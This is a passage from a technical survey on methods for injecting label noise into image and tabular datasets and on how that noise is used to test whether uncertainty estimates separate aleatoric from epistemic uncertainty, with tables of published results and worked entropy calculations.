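| Symmetric flips | Random | Random wrong class |
| Nearest-neighbor relabeling | Random | Class of the nearest example from another class |
| Attribute-mean noise | Mostly those near the average of each measurement | Random wrong class |
| Border noise | Those near the border between classes | A neighboring class |
| Distillation | Those that a network finds similar to another class | That class |
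| Concentrated noise | One whole cluster in each class | One fixed wrong class |
| Cluster-Based Noise | All those close to randomly chosen points | The nearest other class |

How a noise procedure selects the examples to mislabel matters most for uncertainty. If it selects them at random, no model can predict which labels are wrong, so some label uncertainty remains however much data there is. If it selects them by their position in feature space, a model can learn where the wrong labels are and predict them with confidence.

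### Nearest-neighbor relabeling

Seo, Kim and Han (2019), in *Combinatorial Inference against Label Noise*, used nearest neighbors to imitate confusion between visually similar classes. The R package by Sáez, called noisemodel, includes an adapted version. The rule in noisemodel's *Symmetric nearest-neighbor label noise* amounts to four steps:

1. Choose a feature space. The package uses the input measurements as they are.
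2. Pick a share γ of the examples at random, regardless of class.
3. For each picked example, find the nearest example of a different class.
4. Replace the picked example's label with that neighbor's label.

A program should search a saved copy of the original labels, so that early changes don't affect later ones. The new label always differs from the old one, so the flip rate equals the selection rate.

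The copied label must come from the nearest neighbor of a different class, because in most datasets an example's nearest neighbor usually belongs to its own class. If that is true of 95% of examples, copying the nearest neighbor's label regardless of class changes only 5% of the picked labels. Picking 30% of the examples would then make 1.5% of the labels wrong instead of 30%.

With two classes, the feature space has no effect, because the nearest example of a different class always has the only other label. The procedure is then the same as ordinary symmetric flipping.

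With more than two classes, nearest-neighbor noise makes the wrong labels more predictable than symmetric noise does. Suppose ten classes are well separated, every dog is closer to the cats than to any other class, and the flip rate is 0.3. A dog is then labeled "dog" with probability 0.7 and "cat" with probability 0.3, so the entropy of its label is 0.61 nats. Symmetric noise spreads the same 0.3 over nine classes, which raises the entropy to 1.27 nats. Nearest-neighbor noise also changes the most probable class at a lower flip rate, above 0.5 instead of above 0.9.

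A transition matrix can overstate the entropy of this noise. If half of the dogs are closest to cats and half to horses, the row for dogs has 0.7 for "dog" and 0.15 for each of the other two, which gives an entropy of 0.82 nats. But a dog's position in feature space determines which wrong label it can get. Given that position, the label is "dog" with probability 0.7 and the one possible wrong label with probability 0.3, so the remaining entropy is 0.61 nats.

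The injected noise depends on the feature space. If a table of animals gives weight in grams and height in metres, weight determines almost every neighbour. Distances between raw pixels partly reflect brightness and background. Seo and colleagues avoided this by using features from a network trained on the clean dataset. However, such a network can pack each class so tightly that all its members have the same neighbouring class, which reduces the method to pair flips.

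Seo and colleagues tested the noise on CUB-200, which has about 30 photographs of each of 200 bird species. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training method | Symmetric, 25% | Nearest neighbor, 25% | Symmetric, 50% | Nearest neighbor, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 63.7% | 65.2% | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| Co-teaching | 68.2% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 75.2% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 49.3% |
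| Combinatorial method with co-teaching | 75.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 52.5% |

An ordinary network does no worse with nearest-neighbor noise than with symmetric noise, but training methods designed for noisy labels help much less. At 50% noise, generalized cross-entropy adds 18.5 percentage points of accuracy under symmetric noise and 1.6 under nearest-neighbor noise. Another table in the paper lists the ordinary network's accuracy under nearest-neighbor noise as 42.8% instead of 47.7%, which would make the gain there 6.4 points, about a third of the gain under symmetric noise.

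The loss on a wrong label helps explain the difference. If a network has learned the label probabilities at a flip rate of 0.25, a correct label has a loss of 0.29 nats. Under symmetric noise, each of the 199 wrong labels has a probability of about 0.001 and a loss of 6.7 nats, so wrong labels are easy to spot. If all the flips go to one similar species, the wrong label has a probability of 0.25 and a loss of only 1.4 nats.

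Seo and colleagues' combinatorial method divides the species into two groups in 100 different ways, trains a classifier for each division, and combines their predictions. A flip between two species in the same group doesn't change the group label, so each classifier is trained on less noise. All the accuracies are each method's best from any epoch. Picking that epoch requires clean test labels, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

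### Noise near the border

Noise filters search a dataset for wrong labels, and researchers usually test them on labels flipped at random. Garcia, Lehmann and colleagues (2019) argue in *New Label Noise Injection Methods for the Evaluation of Noise Filters* that wrong labels near the borders between classes make a harder and more realistic test. They propose two ways to choose which examples to mislabel.

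noisemodel's *Neighborwise borderline label noise* divides each example's distance to the nearest example of its own class by its distance to the nearest example of another class, then relabels the examples with the highest ratios. A dog that is 0.2 from the nearest dog and 0.5 from the nearest cat has a ratio of 0.4. One that is 0.3 from the nearest dog and 0.1 from the nearest cat has a ratio of 3, so the procedure relabels it first. The ratio can also be high for an outlier far from any border. For example, a dog that is 5 from the nearest dog and 6 from the nearest cat has a ratio of 0.83.

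The other way is to fit a border and measure each example's distance from it. *Non-linearwise borderline label noise* does this with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved borders, and relabels the examples closest to the border. Both versions in noisemodel take the new label from the example's nearest neighbors in other classes.

Neither rule makes any random choices, so the position of an example determines whether its label is wrong. Suppose a measurement runs from 0 to 100, with cats spread evenly below 50 and dogs above it. Relabeling the 20% of examples nearest the border gives every animal between 40 and 60 the wrong label. With unlimited data, three classifiers would score as follows:

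| Classifier | Agreement with noisy labels | Accuracy on true classes |
|---|---|---|
| True border at 50 | 80% | 100% |
| Best single border, at 40 or 60 | 90% | 90% |
| Three borders, at 40, 50 and 60 | 100% | 80% |

A learner that can draw only one border will move it to the wrong place. A more flexible learner fits the noisy labels perfectly but predicts the true classes less accurately.

Other procedures flip labels at random, but with a higher probability near the border. The *gam_bor_ln* procedure, also in noisemodel, measures each example's distance to a fitted border and picks examples with a probability that follows a gamma distribution over that distance. The shape setting determines whether the noise is heaviest at the border or a little way from it.

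*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) introduces a family called polynomial margin diminishing noise. For two classes, it describes the noise with two functions of the input x:

τ₁₀(x) = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1, x) and τ₀₁(x) = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0, x)

The flip probability falls with distance from the border. For example, suppose class 1 is "dog" and η is the probability that a picture shows a dog. If the label of a dog picture flips with probability 2(1 − η)², that probability is 50% at the border (η = 0.5), 18% at η = 0.7 and 2% at η = 0.9. A clear picture of a dog almost always keeps its label, so a network can still learn from the clear examples.

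### Concentrated noise and the most common nearby label

A k-nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the plurality label, which is the most common label nearby. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that image networks behave in much the same way. A network's output probabilities for a test image resemble the shares of each label among nearby training images.

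To check this, they compared a CIFAR-10 network's outputs for each test image with the labels of that image's nearest neighbors. The two distributions were usually close. But they chose the number of neighbors, between 10 and 300, separately for each image to get the best match, so the agreement looks better than it would with a fixed number.

If the network follows the plurality label, wrong labels only matter where they outnumber the right ones. With k neighbors and K classes, the probability that the plurality label is correct is

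Σ k!/(n₁! · … · n_K!) · q₁ⁿ¹ · … · q_Kⁿᴷ

where nⱼ is the number of neighbors labeled j and qⱼ is the probability of that label. The sum runs over all combinations in which the true class has more neighbors than any other.

Suppose a picture of a dog has five neighbors, all clear pictures of dogs, and the flip rate is 0.4. With ten classes and symmetric noise, "dog" is the most common label among the neighbors 84% of the time, because the wrong labels rarely coincide. If every flip changes "dog" to "cat", this falls to 68%. Both percentages get closer to 100% with more neighbors.

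Drory and colleagues computed such curves for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared them with trained networks, using early stopping to limit memorization. The curves matched the general pattern. Under symmetric noise, accuracy dropped noticeably only as the noise level approached 90%. When all mislabelled examples in a class had the same wrong label, it began to drop at about 50%.

All these flips were spread randomly within each class. To concentrate the noise, Drory and colleagues proceeded as follows:

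1. Train a network on the clean labels and use its last hidden layer as the feature space.
2. Divide each class into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
3. Choose one cluster in each class and give all its examples the same wrong label.

With ten clusters per class, about 10% of the labels become wrong, and with two clusters about 50%. This resembles the annotator who labels every poodle "cat". The labels of a test image's neighbors are then almost all right or almost all wrong, so accuracy should equal the share of correct labels. On MNIST, a network reached about 100% accuracy when 20% of the training labels were changed at random, but about 80% when the same amount of noise was concentrated.

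### What more data does

The table below shows the effect of concentrating all the wrong labels in one part of the feature space while the overall flip rate stays at 0.2. It assumes two classes and clear pictures. The last column shows how often a model that has learned everything about the labels is wrong about the true class.

| Share of examples in the noisy part | Flip rate there | Average label entropy (nats) | Errors on true classes |
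|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0% |
| 33% | 0.6 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0 | 20% |

As the noise becomes more concentrated, less uncertainty remains about the next label. In the last row no uncertainty remains, so the label noise is no longer aleatoric, and with enough data the model is certain of its predictions but gets the true class wrong for a fifth of the examples. The error rate is highest when the local flip rate is just above one half, because wrong labels are then in the majority over the largest possible area, which contains nearly 40% of the examples.

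Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, tested this with noise that depends on how a network sees each image. They wanted a feature space in which similarities between classes remain visible. An ordinary network tends to crowd the members of a class together, so they used distillation, a technique for training one network on another's outputs:

1. Train a "teacher" network on the clean dataset.
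2. Divide its logits by a temperature above 1 before applying softmax. Logits of 8, 4 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.001. At a temperature of 4, they give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the similarity to the second class becomes more visible.
3. Train a "student" network of the same size on a mixture of these softened probabilities and the original labels.
4. Find the examples to which the student gives a high probability of another class, and change their labels to that class.

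On MNIST, the average variance of the features within a class rose from 78 to 564, while test accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. Variance also rises if the network produces larger feature values, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the classes moved closer together.

They then trained networks on different amounts of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 35% of the labels wrong. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

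| Label noise | 1% of the training data | 10% | 40% | 70% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 70% | 82% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Class-dependent | 62% | 76% | 86% | 87% | 89% |
| Concentrated | 65% | 74% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Distillation | 66% | 77% | 75% | 75% | 76% |

More data raises accuracy from 70% to 89% under symmetric noise, but under distillation noise accuracy stays between 75% and 77% whether the network trains on a tenth of the data or all of it. The network learns what the classes look like from the first few images, but with more images it also learns where the wrong labels are.

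Concentrated noise was less harmful here than the experiment by Drory and colleagues would suggest, since 83% is well above the 65% of labels that were correct. Algan and Ulusoy assigned random labels to clusters, whereas Drory and colleagues always changed a class to the same wrong one. Inconsistent wrong labels are harder to learn, and the network fit the random cluster labels more slowly than any other kind of noise.

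The validation labels provide more direct evidence that the network learned the mistakes, because Algan and Ulusoy added the same kind of noise to them. With symmetric flips and K classes, the earlier formula for a classifier's agreement with noisy labels becomes

a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ/(K − 1)

where a is its accuracy on the true classes. With an accuracy of 89%, ten classes and a flip rate of 0.35, this is 58%, exactly what the experiment found. For the network trained with distillation noise, whose accuracy was 76%, the formula gives 50%, but it matched 83%. Only 65% of the validation labels were right, so the network must have reproduced at least half of the wrong ones.

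A team without clean test labels would wrongly conclude that the network was more accurate with 15% distillation noise than with 5% symmetric noise. With the distillation noise, it matched 95% of the validation labels, but its true accuracy was 84%. With the symmetric noise, it matched 88% of the validation labels and had a true accuracy of 91%.

Methods that reduce memorization don't help much when label errors follow a pattern. On CIFAR-100 with 45% noise, dropout improved test accuracy by 21% under symmetric noise and 30% under class-dependent noise, but only 6% under distillation noise and 1% under concentrated noise.

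### Human mistakes in CIFAR-10N

CIFAR-10N lets researchers compare injected noise with human mistakes. It contains three human labels for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, from 747 workers who labeled about 200 images each. It combines these labels into five noisy datasets. Picking one of the three labels at random for each image gives a dataset in which 17–18% of the labels are wrong.

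*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) reports that networks trained on labels with human mistakes were up to 6% less accurate than networks trained on class-dependent noise with the same transition matrix. The two datasets have the same flip rates for every pair of classes, so the difference must come from which images are mislabelled.

Lim and colleagues tested whether networks learn these mistakes as a pattern. For each label, they estimated the probability that a network predicts it when the example is in the training set and when it is left out. The difference between the two probabilities measures memorization. If both are high, the network could infer the label from other images. To estimate these probabilities, they trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the labels under study.

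The difference between the two probabilities was misleading on its own. More of the injected wrong labels than of the human ones had low memorization scores, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. A score can also be low because both probabilities are low, which means the network doesn't learn the label at all, and this was common for injected noise. For human mistakes, both probabilities were more often high, meaning the network predicted the annotator's wrong label even without training on the example.

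The mistakes with both probabilities above 0.6 formed small groups in CLIP's feature space. Many were deer labeled "horse", or airplanes labeled "ship" or "bird", so the wrong label usually belonged to a neighboring class. Some of the deer looked more like moose, which have no class in CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most probable label is wrong for at most 4% of images even in the noisiest version, so these groups are probably a small part of the human noise.

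Lim and colleagues designed Cluster-Based Noise to imitate the groups. They object to placing noise along a network's border because networks and people find different images difficult. Their procedure is:

1. Compute each image's CLIP features and place the images on a map with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar images close together.
2. Find the average position of each class on the map.
3. Choose several random points within each class.
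4. Relabel every image of that class within a radius r of one of these points. The new label is the class with the nearest average position.

The tester has to adjust the number of points and the radius to reach the intended flip rate. Also, t-SNE preserves distances between groups less reliably than distances within them, so the "nearest" class can depend on the particular map it produces.

The table compares accuracy on clean test images under border noise (polynomial margin diminishing) and Cluster-Based Noise, both at 35%.

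| Training method | CIFAR-10, border | CIFAR-10, clusters | CIFAR-100, border | CIFAR-100, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 84.4% | 75.4% | 63.4% | 46.2% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 84.7% | 77.7% | 63.1% | 39.6% |
| Progressive label correction | 86.1% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 42.7% |
| LRA-Diffusion | 97.1% | 91.7% | 77.9% | 50.3% |
| LRA-Diffusion with soft neighbor labels | 97.3% | 92.8% | 78.9% | 58.8% |

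Every method does worse with clusters, and on CIFAR-100 generalized cross-entropy and progressive label correction fall below the ordinary log loss. Lim and colleagues also tested a higher noise level, reported as 75% in one sentence but 70% in the results table. At that level, training with the log loss reached 46.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with border noise and 27.2% with clusters.

The best results come from methods that use CLIP features to look up the labels of similar images. LRA-Diffusion takes a label from one of the 10 to 50 nearest neighbors. Lim and colleagues' version with soft neighbor labels uses the label shares among the 100 nearest and gives the image's own label a weight of 0.3. If a cluster contains 40 mislabeled images, the ten nearest neighbors of an image at its center all have wrong labels, but 60 of the 100 nearest may have the right one. The larger neighborhood helps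 only if the cluster is smaller than the neighborhood.

### Labels from imperfect classifiers

A tester can let trained classifiers label the images and keep their mistakes instead of designing the noise pattern. The PL-IDN benchmark by Gu and colleagues uses a pool of imperfect classifiers to label CIFAR-10 images. Worse classifiers produce more noise, and in the three published versions about 11%, 19% and 48% of the labels are wrong.

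Islam and colleagues also use classifiers to produce the labels, but they make the images harder to classify first. Their method, CILN, blurs or otherwise degrades each image, shows it to a pool of classifiers (four for CIFAR-10), and uses the prediction of one, chosen at random, as the observed label. The tester can then train a new network with these labels on either the degraded images or the originals. An optional filter keeps only images that all the classifiers labeled correctly before the change, so any later mistake must come from the degradation.

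Only some of this noise is random. If three of the four classifiers say "dog" and one says "cat", the random draw leaves 0.56 nats of uncertainty about the label. If all four mistake a blurred dog for a cat, the label is always "cat", and a model that can recognize such images will learn to predict that label.

Networks performed similarly on both benchmarks at noise rates of about 10% and 20%. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on the original images at higher noise rates and tested on clean images.

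| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | Log loss | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, poor classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| CILN, random pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| CILN, low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| CILN, pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

With CILN, the two methods designed for noisy labels, Co-teaching and DivideMix, do worse than ordinary training. Islam and colleagues attribute this to attractor classes, which collect wrong labels from many other classes. With random pixel noise, the share of images labeled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. A network quickly learns to predict such a common label, so the wrong labels have low losses. Both methods then keep them and reject correct labels that are harder to fit.

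At similar noise rates, the label distributions were also closer than PL-IDN's to those of CIFAR-10H, which has roughly 50 human votes per image. The closest settings all involved mild changes such as light frost or fog. This supports using mild degradation to imitate human labelling, but it provides little evidence about the high noise rates at which the training methods failed. The CIFAR-10H voters saw the ordinary images and rarely made mistakes, and Islam and colleagues caution that these votes don't show how people would label severely degraded images.

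Islam and colleagues measure how strongly noise depends on the individual image by calculating the average squared distance between each image's label probabilities and the average for its class. The result is zero for class-dependent noise. It is 0.32 if a fifth of the dog images always have the label "cat" and the rest never do. It was positive in all 45 of their CIFAR-10 settings.

The measure requires each image's label probabilities, which a dataset with one label per image doesn't provide. If one treats each observed label as certain, random flips at a rate of 0.2 also give 0.32, because a fifth of the dogs again have the label "cat". With only one label per image, one therefore has to compare flip rates between groups of similar images, which requires knowing the true classes.

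## What injected noise shows about uncertainty estimates

Disentanglement is a method's ability to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. When researchers flip more of the training labels at random, a method with this property should give a higher aleatoric estimate and about the same epistemic estimate. When they add training data from the same source, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should not change.

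Experiments only partly confirm this. Aleatoric estimates nearly always rise with the flip rate, but they also change with the size of the training set. As the flip rate rises, epistemic estimates hardly change in some networks and rise steeply in others.

The prediction about epistemic uncertainty is also disputed, since Wimmer and colleagues expect it to rise somewhat with the flip rate. The ceiling on total entropy limits what an experiment can detect. With ten classes, symmetric noise at a flip rate of 0.5 raises the aleatoric part to 1.79 of a possible 2.30 nats, which leaves at most 0.51 for the epistemic part. At a flip rate of 0.9, the aleatoric part reaches the ceiling, so the epistemic part must be zero whatever the models have learned.

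Wimmer and colleagues make the same point with a learner that has seen no data. Such a learner should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty, so the decomposition leaves zero for aleatoric uncertainty, however noisy the labels are.

De Jong and colleagues demonstrate the problem using two classes of points that overlap more and more toward the right. The epistemic estimate of a small network with dropout should be high wherever there is no data. It rose past the left edge of the data, where the classes were distinct, but not past the right edge, where the aleatoric estimate was already high. The limit matters only when the sampled models disagree strongly. For the nearly identical dog photographs, the epistemic part was only 0.005 nats after a hundred labels, well below the limit.

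### Changing up to 75% of the labels

Wimmer and colleagues tested their expectation on 6,000 artificial examples, each with two measurements and one of four class labels. They randomly changed between 1% and 75% of the labels, then trained a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, and an ensemble of small neural networks. The aleatoric estimates of both ensembles rose with the noise. The forest's epistemic estimate rose slightly, as they had expected, but the neural networks' estimate stayed close to zero at every noise level.

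Even at 75% noise, the forest's aleatoric estimate remained moderate, which is much too low. If a program redraws 75% of the labels from all four classes, a clear example keeps its label with probability 0.44, and the entropy of the label is 1.30 nats out of a possible 1.39. If the program always picks a wrong class instead, the entropy reaches the maximum. In a separate test, the forest's aleatoric estimate fell considerably as the trees became deeper, although accuracy changed little. Deep trees can memorize individual labels, which makes each tree too certain.

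The same researchers also varied the amount of training data. They trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, whose labels are nearly all correct. The aleatoric estimate fell from 71% of the maximum with 1% of the images to 5% with all of them, while the epistemic estimate fell from 23% to 7%. More data therefore mostly removed uncertainty that the decomposition had classified as irreducible.

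### A score for disentanglement

De Jong and colleagues combined the two predictions into a single score. They point out that the test has to check both that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty and that it ignores the other kind, a property they call orthogonality. Without the second check, a method could report the total uncertainty under both names and pass, because both numbers would rise when they should.

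The first experiment trains the same model on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. The second uses all the data and shuffles between 0% and 100% of the training labels in steps of 10%. Both experiments use the same four datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a table of chemical measurements for three types of wine, and recordings of brain activity from nine people imagining one of four movements.

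They compared four ways of obtaining several models: ensembles of ten networks, dropout with 50 passes, DropConnect, and Flipout. DropConnect resembles dropout but switches off single connections instead of whole units. Flipout is a Bayesian neural network with random weights only in its last layers. For each method, they computed the two uncertainties with both the entropy decomposition and the logit-based method described earlier.

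Let A and E be the average aleatoric and epistemic estimates on the test set. Let r_size be the correlation of an estimate with the model's error rate across the dataset sizes, and r_noise the same across the noise levels. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is

¼ · [(1 − r_noise(A)) + (1 − r_size(E)) + |r_size(A)| + |r_noise(E)|]

The first two terms are zero if each estimate is perfectly correlated with the error rate in its own experiment. The last two are zero if each estimate is uncorrelated with the error rate in the other experiment. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both estimates can have a correlation of 1 in all four terms, which gives a score of 0.5.

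| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Wine | Brain signals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, dropout | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Entropy, DropConnect | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Entropy, Flipout | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Entropy, ensemble | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Logits, dropout | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Logits, DropConnect | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
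| Logits, Flipout | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Logits, ensemble | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The entropy decomposition has the lower error in 15 of the 16 comparisons. All four versions of the logit method average worse than 0.5, the score for reporting the total twice. De Jong and colleagues name ensembles with the entropy decomposition as the best method overall, but Flipout has the lowest average in their results.

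The logit method does poorly partly because it uses the same predicted means to convert each of its two variances to an entropy. With two classes and a flip rate of 0.2, if the predicted means match the label probabilities, the entropy is 0.50 nats even when the epistemic variance is zero. Flipping labels moves the means closer together, which raises both entropies. In the label noise experiment, the average correlation between the epistemic estimate from logits and the error rate was between 0.91 and 0.99.

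The next table shows the four correlations for the entropy decomposition, averaged over the datasets. The last two columns show averages of absolute values.

| Method | A, more noise (ideal 1) | E, less data (ideal 1) | A, less data (ideal 0) | E, more noise (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| DropConnect | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Flipout | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
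| Ensemble | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

The aleatoric estimate follows the noise closely, but in 13 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset it also rose as the training set grew. The epistemic estimate rose with the noise in 14 of the 16, the direction Wimmer and colleagues expected.

Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate on CIFAR-10 fell with more data rather than rising. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets, so that every model took about the same number of training steps. With only a few hundred images, this encourages memorization, which lowers the aleatoric estimate. When they kept the number of epochs fixed in a test on artificial data, the models underfit the small datasets and their aleatoric estimates were higher. Whether the estimate is too high or too low can therefore depend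 on the length of training, which has nothing to do with the labels.

The ImageNet test used an ensemble of three networks trained from scratch. Because this took so much computation, the test covered only four noise levels and four dataset sizes, with one run of each. The entropy decomposition scored 0.25, compared with 0.41 and 0.42 for two alternatives, one based on the variance between the models and one on how far each pair of models differs. Its epistemic estimate passed the test, because it rose as data was removed and had a correlation of only 0.015 with the error rate under label noise. Its aleatoric estimate followed the noise almost perfectly, but failed because it also had a correlation of 0.95 in the experiment that changed only the amount of data.

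Four points are weak evidence for such a conclusion. Two unrelated series of four normally distributed values have a 50% chance of a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. A correlation near zero can also come from an estimate that rises and then falls.

### Where the score can mislead

Correlation measures how consistently two numbers change together, but not how much they change. In the dog example, the exact Bayesian learner's epistemic uncertainty rises by only 14% as the number of wrong labels among ten goes from zero to two to five, yet its correlation with the share of wrong labels is 0.88. The score would be almost as bad for this learner as for one whose epistemic estimate doubled or tripled.

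The score also works only if uncertainty is a linear function of accuracy, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using a rank correlation instead of the ordinary one for methods where this does not hold. The entropy of noisy labels is not linear in the flip rate, but this alone has little effect on the score. With ten classes and clear images, the true label entropy at their eleven noise levels has a correlation of 0.97 with the flip rate.

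The choice of test labels matters more. If the test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, the best possible error rate equals the flip rate. If the test labels are clean, a learner with unlimited data makes no mistakes on clear images until the program has shuffled every label. The true entropy would then correlate at only 0.35 with the error rate, so a perfect method would do badly on the first term of the score.

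Real networks lose accuracy on the true classes more gradually, because they memorize wrong labels or have too little data for the correct labels to outweigh them. De Jong and colleagues found a roughly linear decline, so accuracy can serve as a measure of noise in their experiments. But part of that decline comes from difficulty in learning, which more data could reduce. Injecting noise therefore probably changes some epistemic uncertainty, although it is supposed to change only aleatoric uncertainty.

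### Pretrained and frozen networks

Many classifiers are pretrained on another dataset. De Jong and colleagues tested this with three networks that started from the same ImageNet weights and trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The error was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for an ensemble trained from scratch, though the main results give that ensemble an error of 0.42. Both correlations that should be near zero were above 0.9, and the epistemic estimates were very small throughout.

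Starting from identical weights probably contributes to this, since the networks' predictions are then likely to differ less. The two ensembles also differed in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone.

Toure and Stephens found a similar effect with a different measure, which takes the size of the changes into account. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and averaged both estimates over clean test images. Their ratio is

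R = (relative change in E)/(relative change in A)

where each change is relative to the estimate without noise. If the aleatoric estimate doubles and the epistemic estimate rises by 10%, R is 0.1. They regard values above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination.

The experiments used Bayesian networks of two designs, with 50 sets of weights drawn from each network. In one design, the whole network was Bayesian and learned from the noisy labels. In the other, a pretrained network stayed frozen and only a Bayesian layer on top of it learned. The table gives the absolute value of R for the entropy decomposition.

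| Labels replaced | Fashion-MNIST, whole network | CIFAR-10, whole network | CIFAR-10, frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.040 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.012 | 1.34 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.74 |

The paper's own approximation of epistemic uncertainty gave similar results, at most 0.05 when the whole network learned and between 0.76 and 1.97 with the frozen network. The results also depended on how models were sampled. On Fashion-MNIST, dropout and a less restricted Bayesian network both gave average ratios of about 0.1 for the entropy decomposition, ten times as high as in the table.

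The epistemic estimate can change noticeably even when the ratio is near zero. Suppose a network trained on clean labels has an aleatoric estimate of 0.1 nats. With half of the labels replaced, the correct value is about 1.7 nats, a rise of 1,600%. A ratio of 0.02 then means that the epistemic estimate changed by 32%. If a frozen network starts at 0.5 nats and rises to the same level, its aleatoric estimate increases by 240%. A ratio of 0.74 then means that its epistemic estimate changed by about 178%. The frozen network still does far worse, but the gap is smaller than the ratios suggest.

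Toure and Stephens conclude that the training regime causes the difference, because nobody trained the frozen features to represent uncertainty. However, their fully trained CIFAR-10 network has only three convolutional layers, while the frozen one is a much larger ResNet, so the architecture may also contribute. Their result and the one from de Jong and colleagues are good evidence that findings from networks trained from scratch don't carry over to pretrained ones. The two results don't establish whether the cause is the features, the shared weights or the small number of uncertain layers.

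### Swapping the labels of two classes

Some researchers add noise to only two classes, which leaves the others for comparison. In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10 and trained ensembles of small networks. The average aleatoric estimate rose with the noise, while the average epistemic estimate stayed about constant, with at most a slight decrease at the highest noise levels.

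The averages match the prediction. But cats and dogs make up only a fifth of the images, so swapping half of their labels adds at most 0.14 nats to the average entropy. A change in the epistemic estimate for cats and dogs could easily go unnoticed in an average over all ten classes.

Aldomà and colleagues also compared individual images. Those with a high aleatoric estimate tended to have a high epistemic estimate too, and this close relationship was almost the same at every noise level, even though the two estimates responded differently to the noise on average.

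*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* reports a less favorable result for simulated genetic sequences in which half of the labels were swapped between two of the six classes. Its uncertainty score was the standard deviation of a class's predicted probability across the sampled models. This measures disagreement among the models, so it is closer to an epistemic estimate. The table shows the factor by which the typical score rose.

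| Method | Two swapped classes | Four untouched classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 90 | 9 |
| Dropout | 74 | 3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 28 | 12 |

The epistemic term of the entropy decomposition also rose for the swapped classes, by factors of 16 to 74. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were fitting the noisy labels. They attribute the effect on the four untouched classes to the layers that all six classes share, since noise in two classes changes the features used for the rest. They also suggest that noise may widen the Bayesian network's distribution over its weights, which would make it less certain about every class, but their experiments cannot confirm this.

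Such large factors are possible because the models were almost certain to begin with. Suppose a sequence has two plausible classes, and p is the probability of one of them. If the logit of p has a standard deviation of s across the sampled models, then p has a standard deviation of about p(1 − p) · s. This is 0.001s at p = 0.999 and 0.25s at p = 0.5, so the score rises by a factor of about 250 even though the spread of the logits is unchanged.

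This would also explain why the amount of noise made little difference. With 15% of the labels swapped, the scores for the two classes had already risen 20- to 52-fold. The calculation gives a factor of 128 for p = 0.85, so most of the increase comes with the first few wrong labels, and going from 15% to 50% only doubles the factor.

Applied to this case, the approximation by Toure and Stephens gives an epistemic term of

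½ · p(1 − p) · s²

For an exact Bayesian learner with n labels, s² is about 1/(n · p(1 − p)), so the flip rate cancels out of the epistemic term, as in the dog example. If a method's logits instead vary by a fixed amount, its epistemic term rises 16-fold when the flip rate goes from 0.01 to 0.2, although the models have learned no less about the labels. Whether noise contaminates the epistemic estimate therefore depends on how well the sampled models approximate the exact calculation. This fits the large differences Toure and Stephens found between sampling methods.

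### The dispute over correlated estimates

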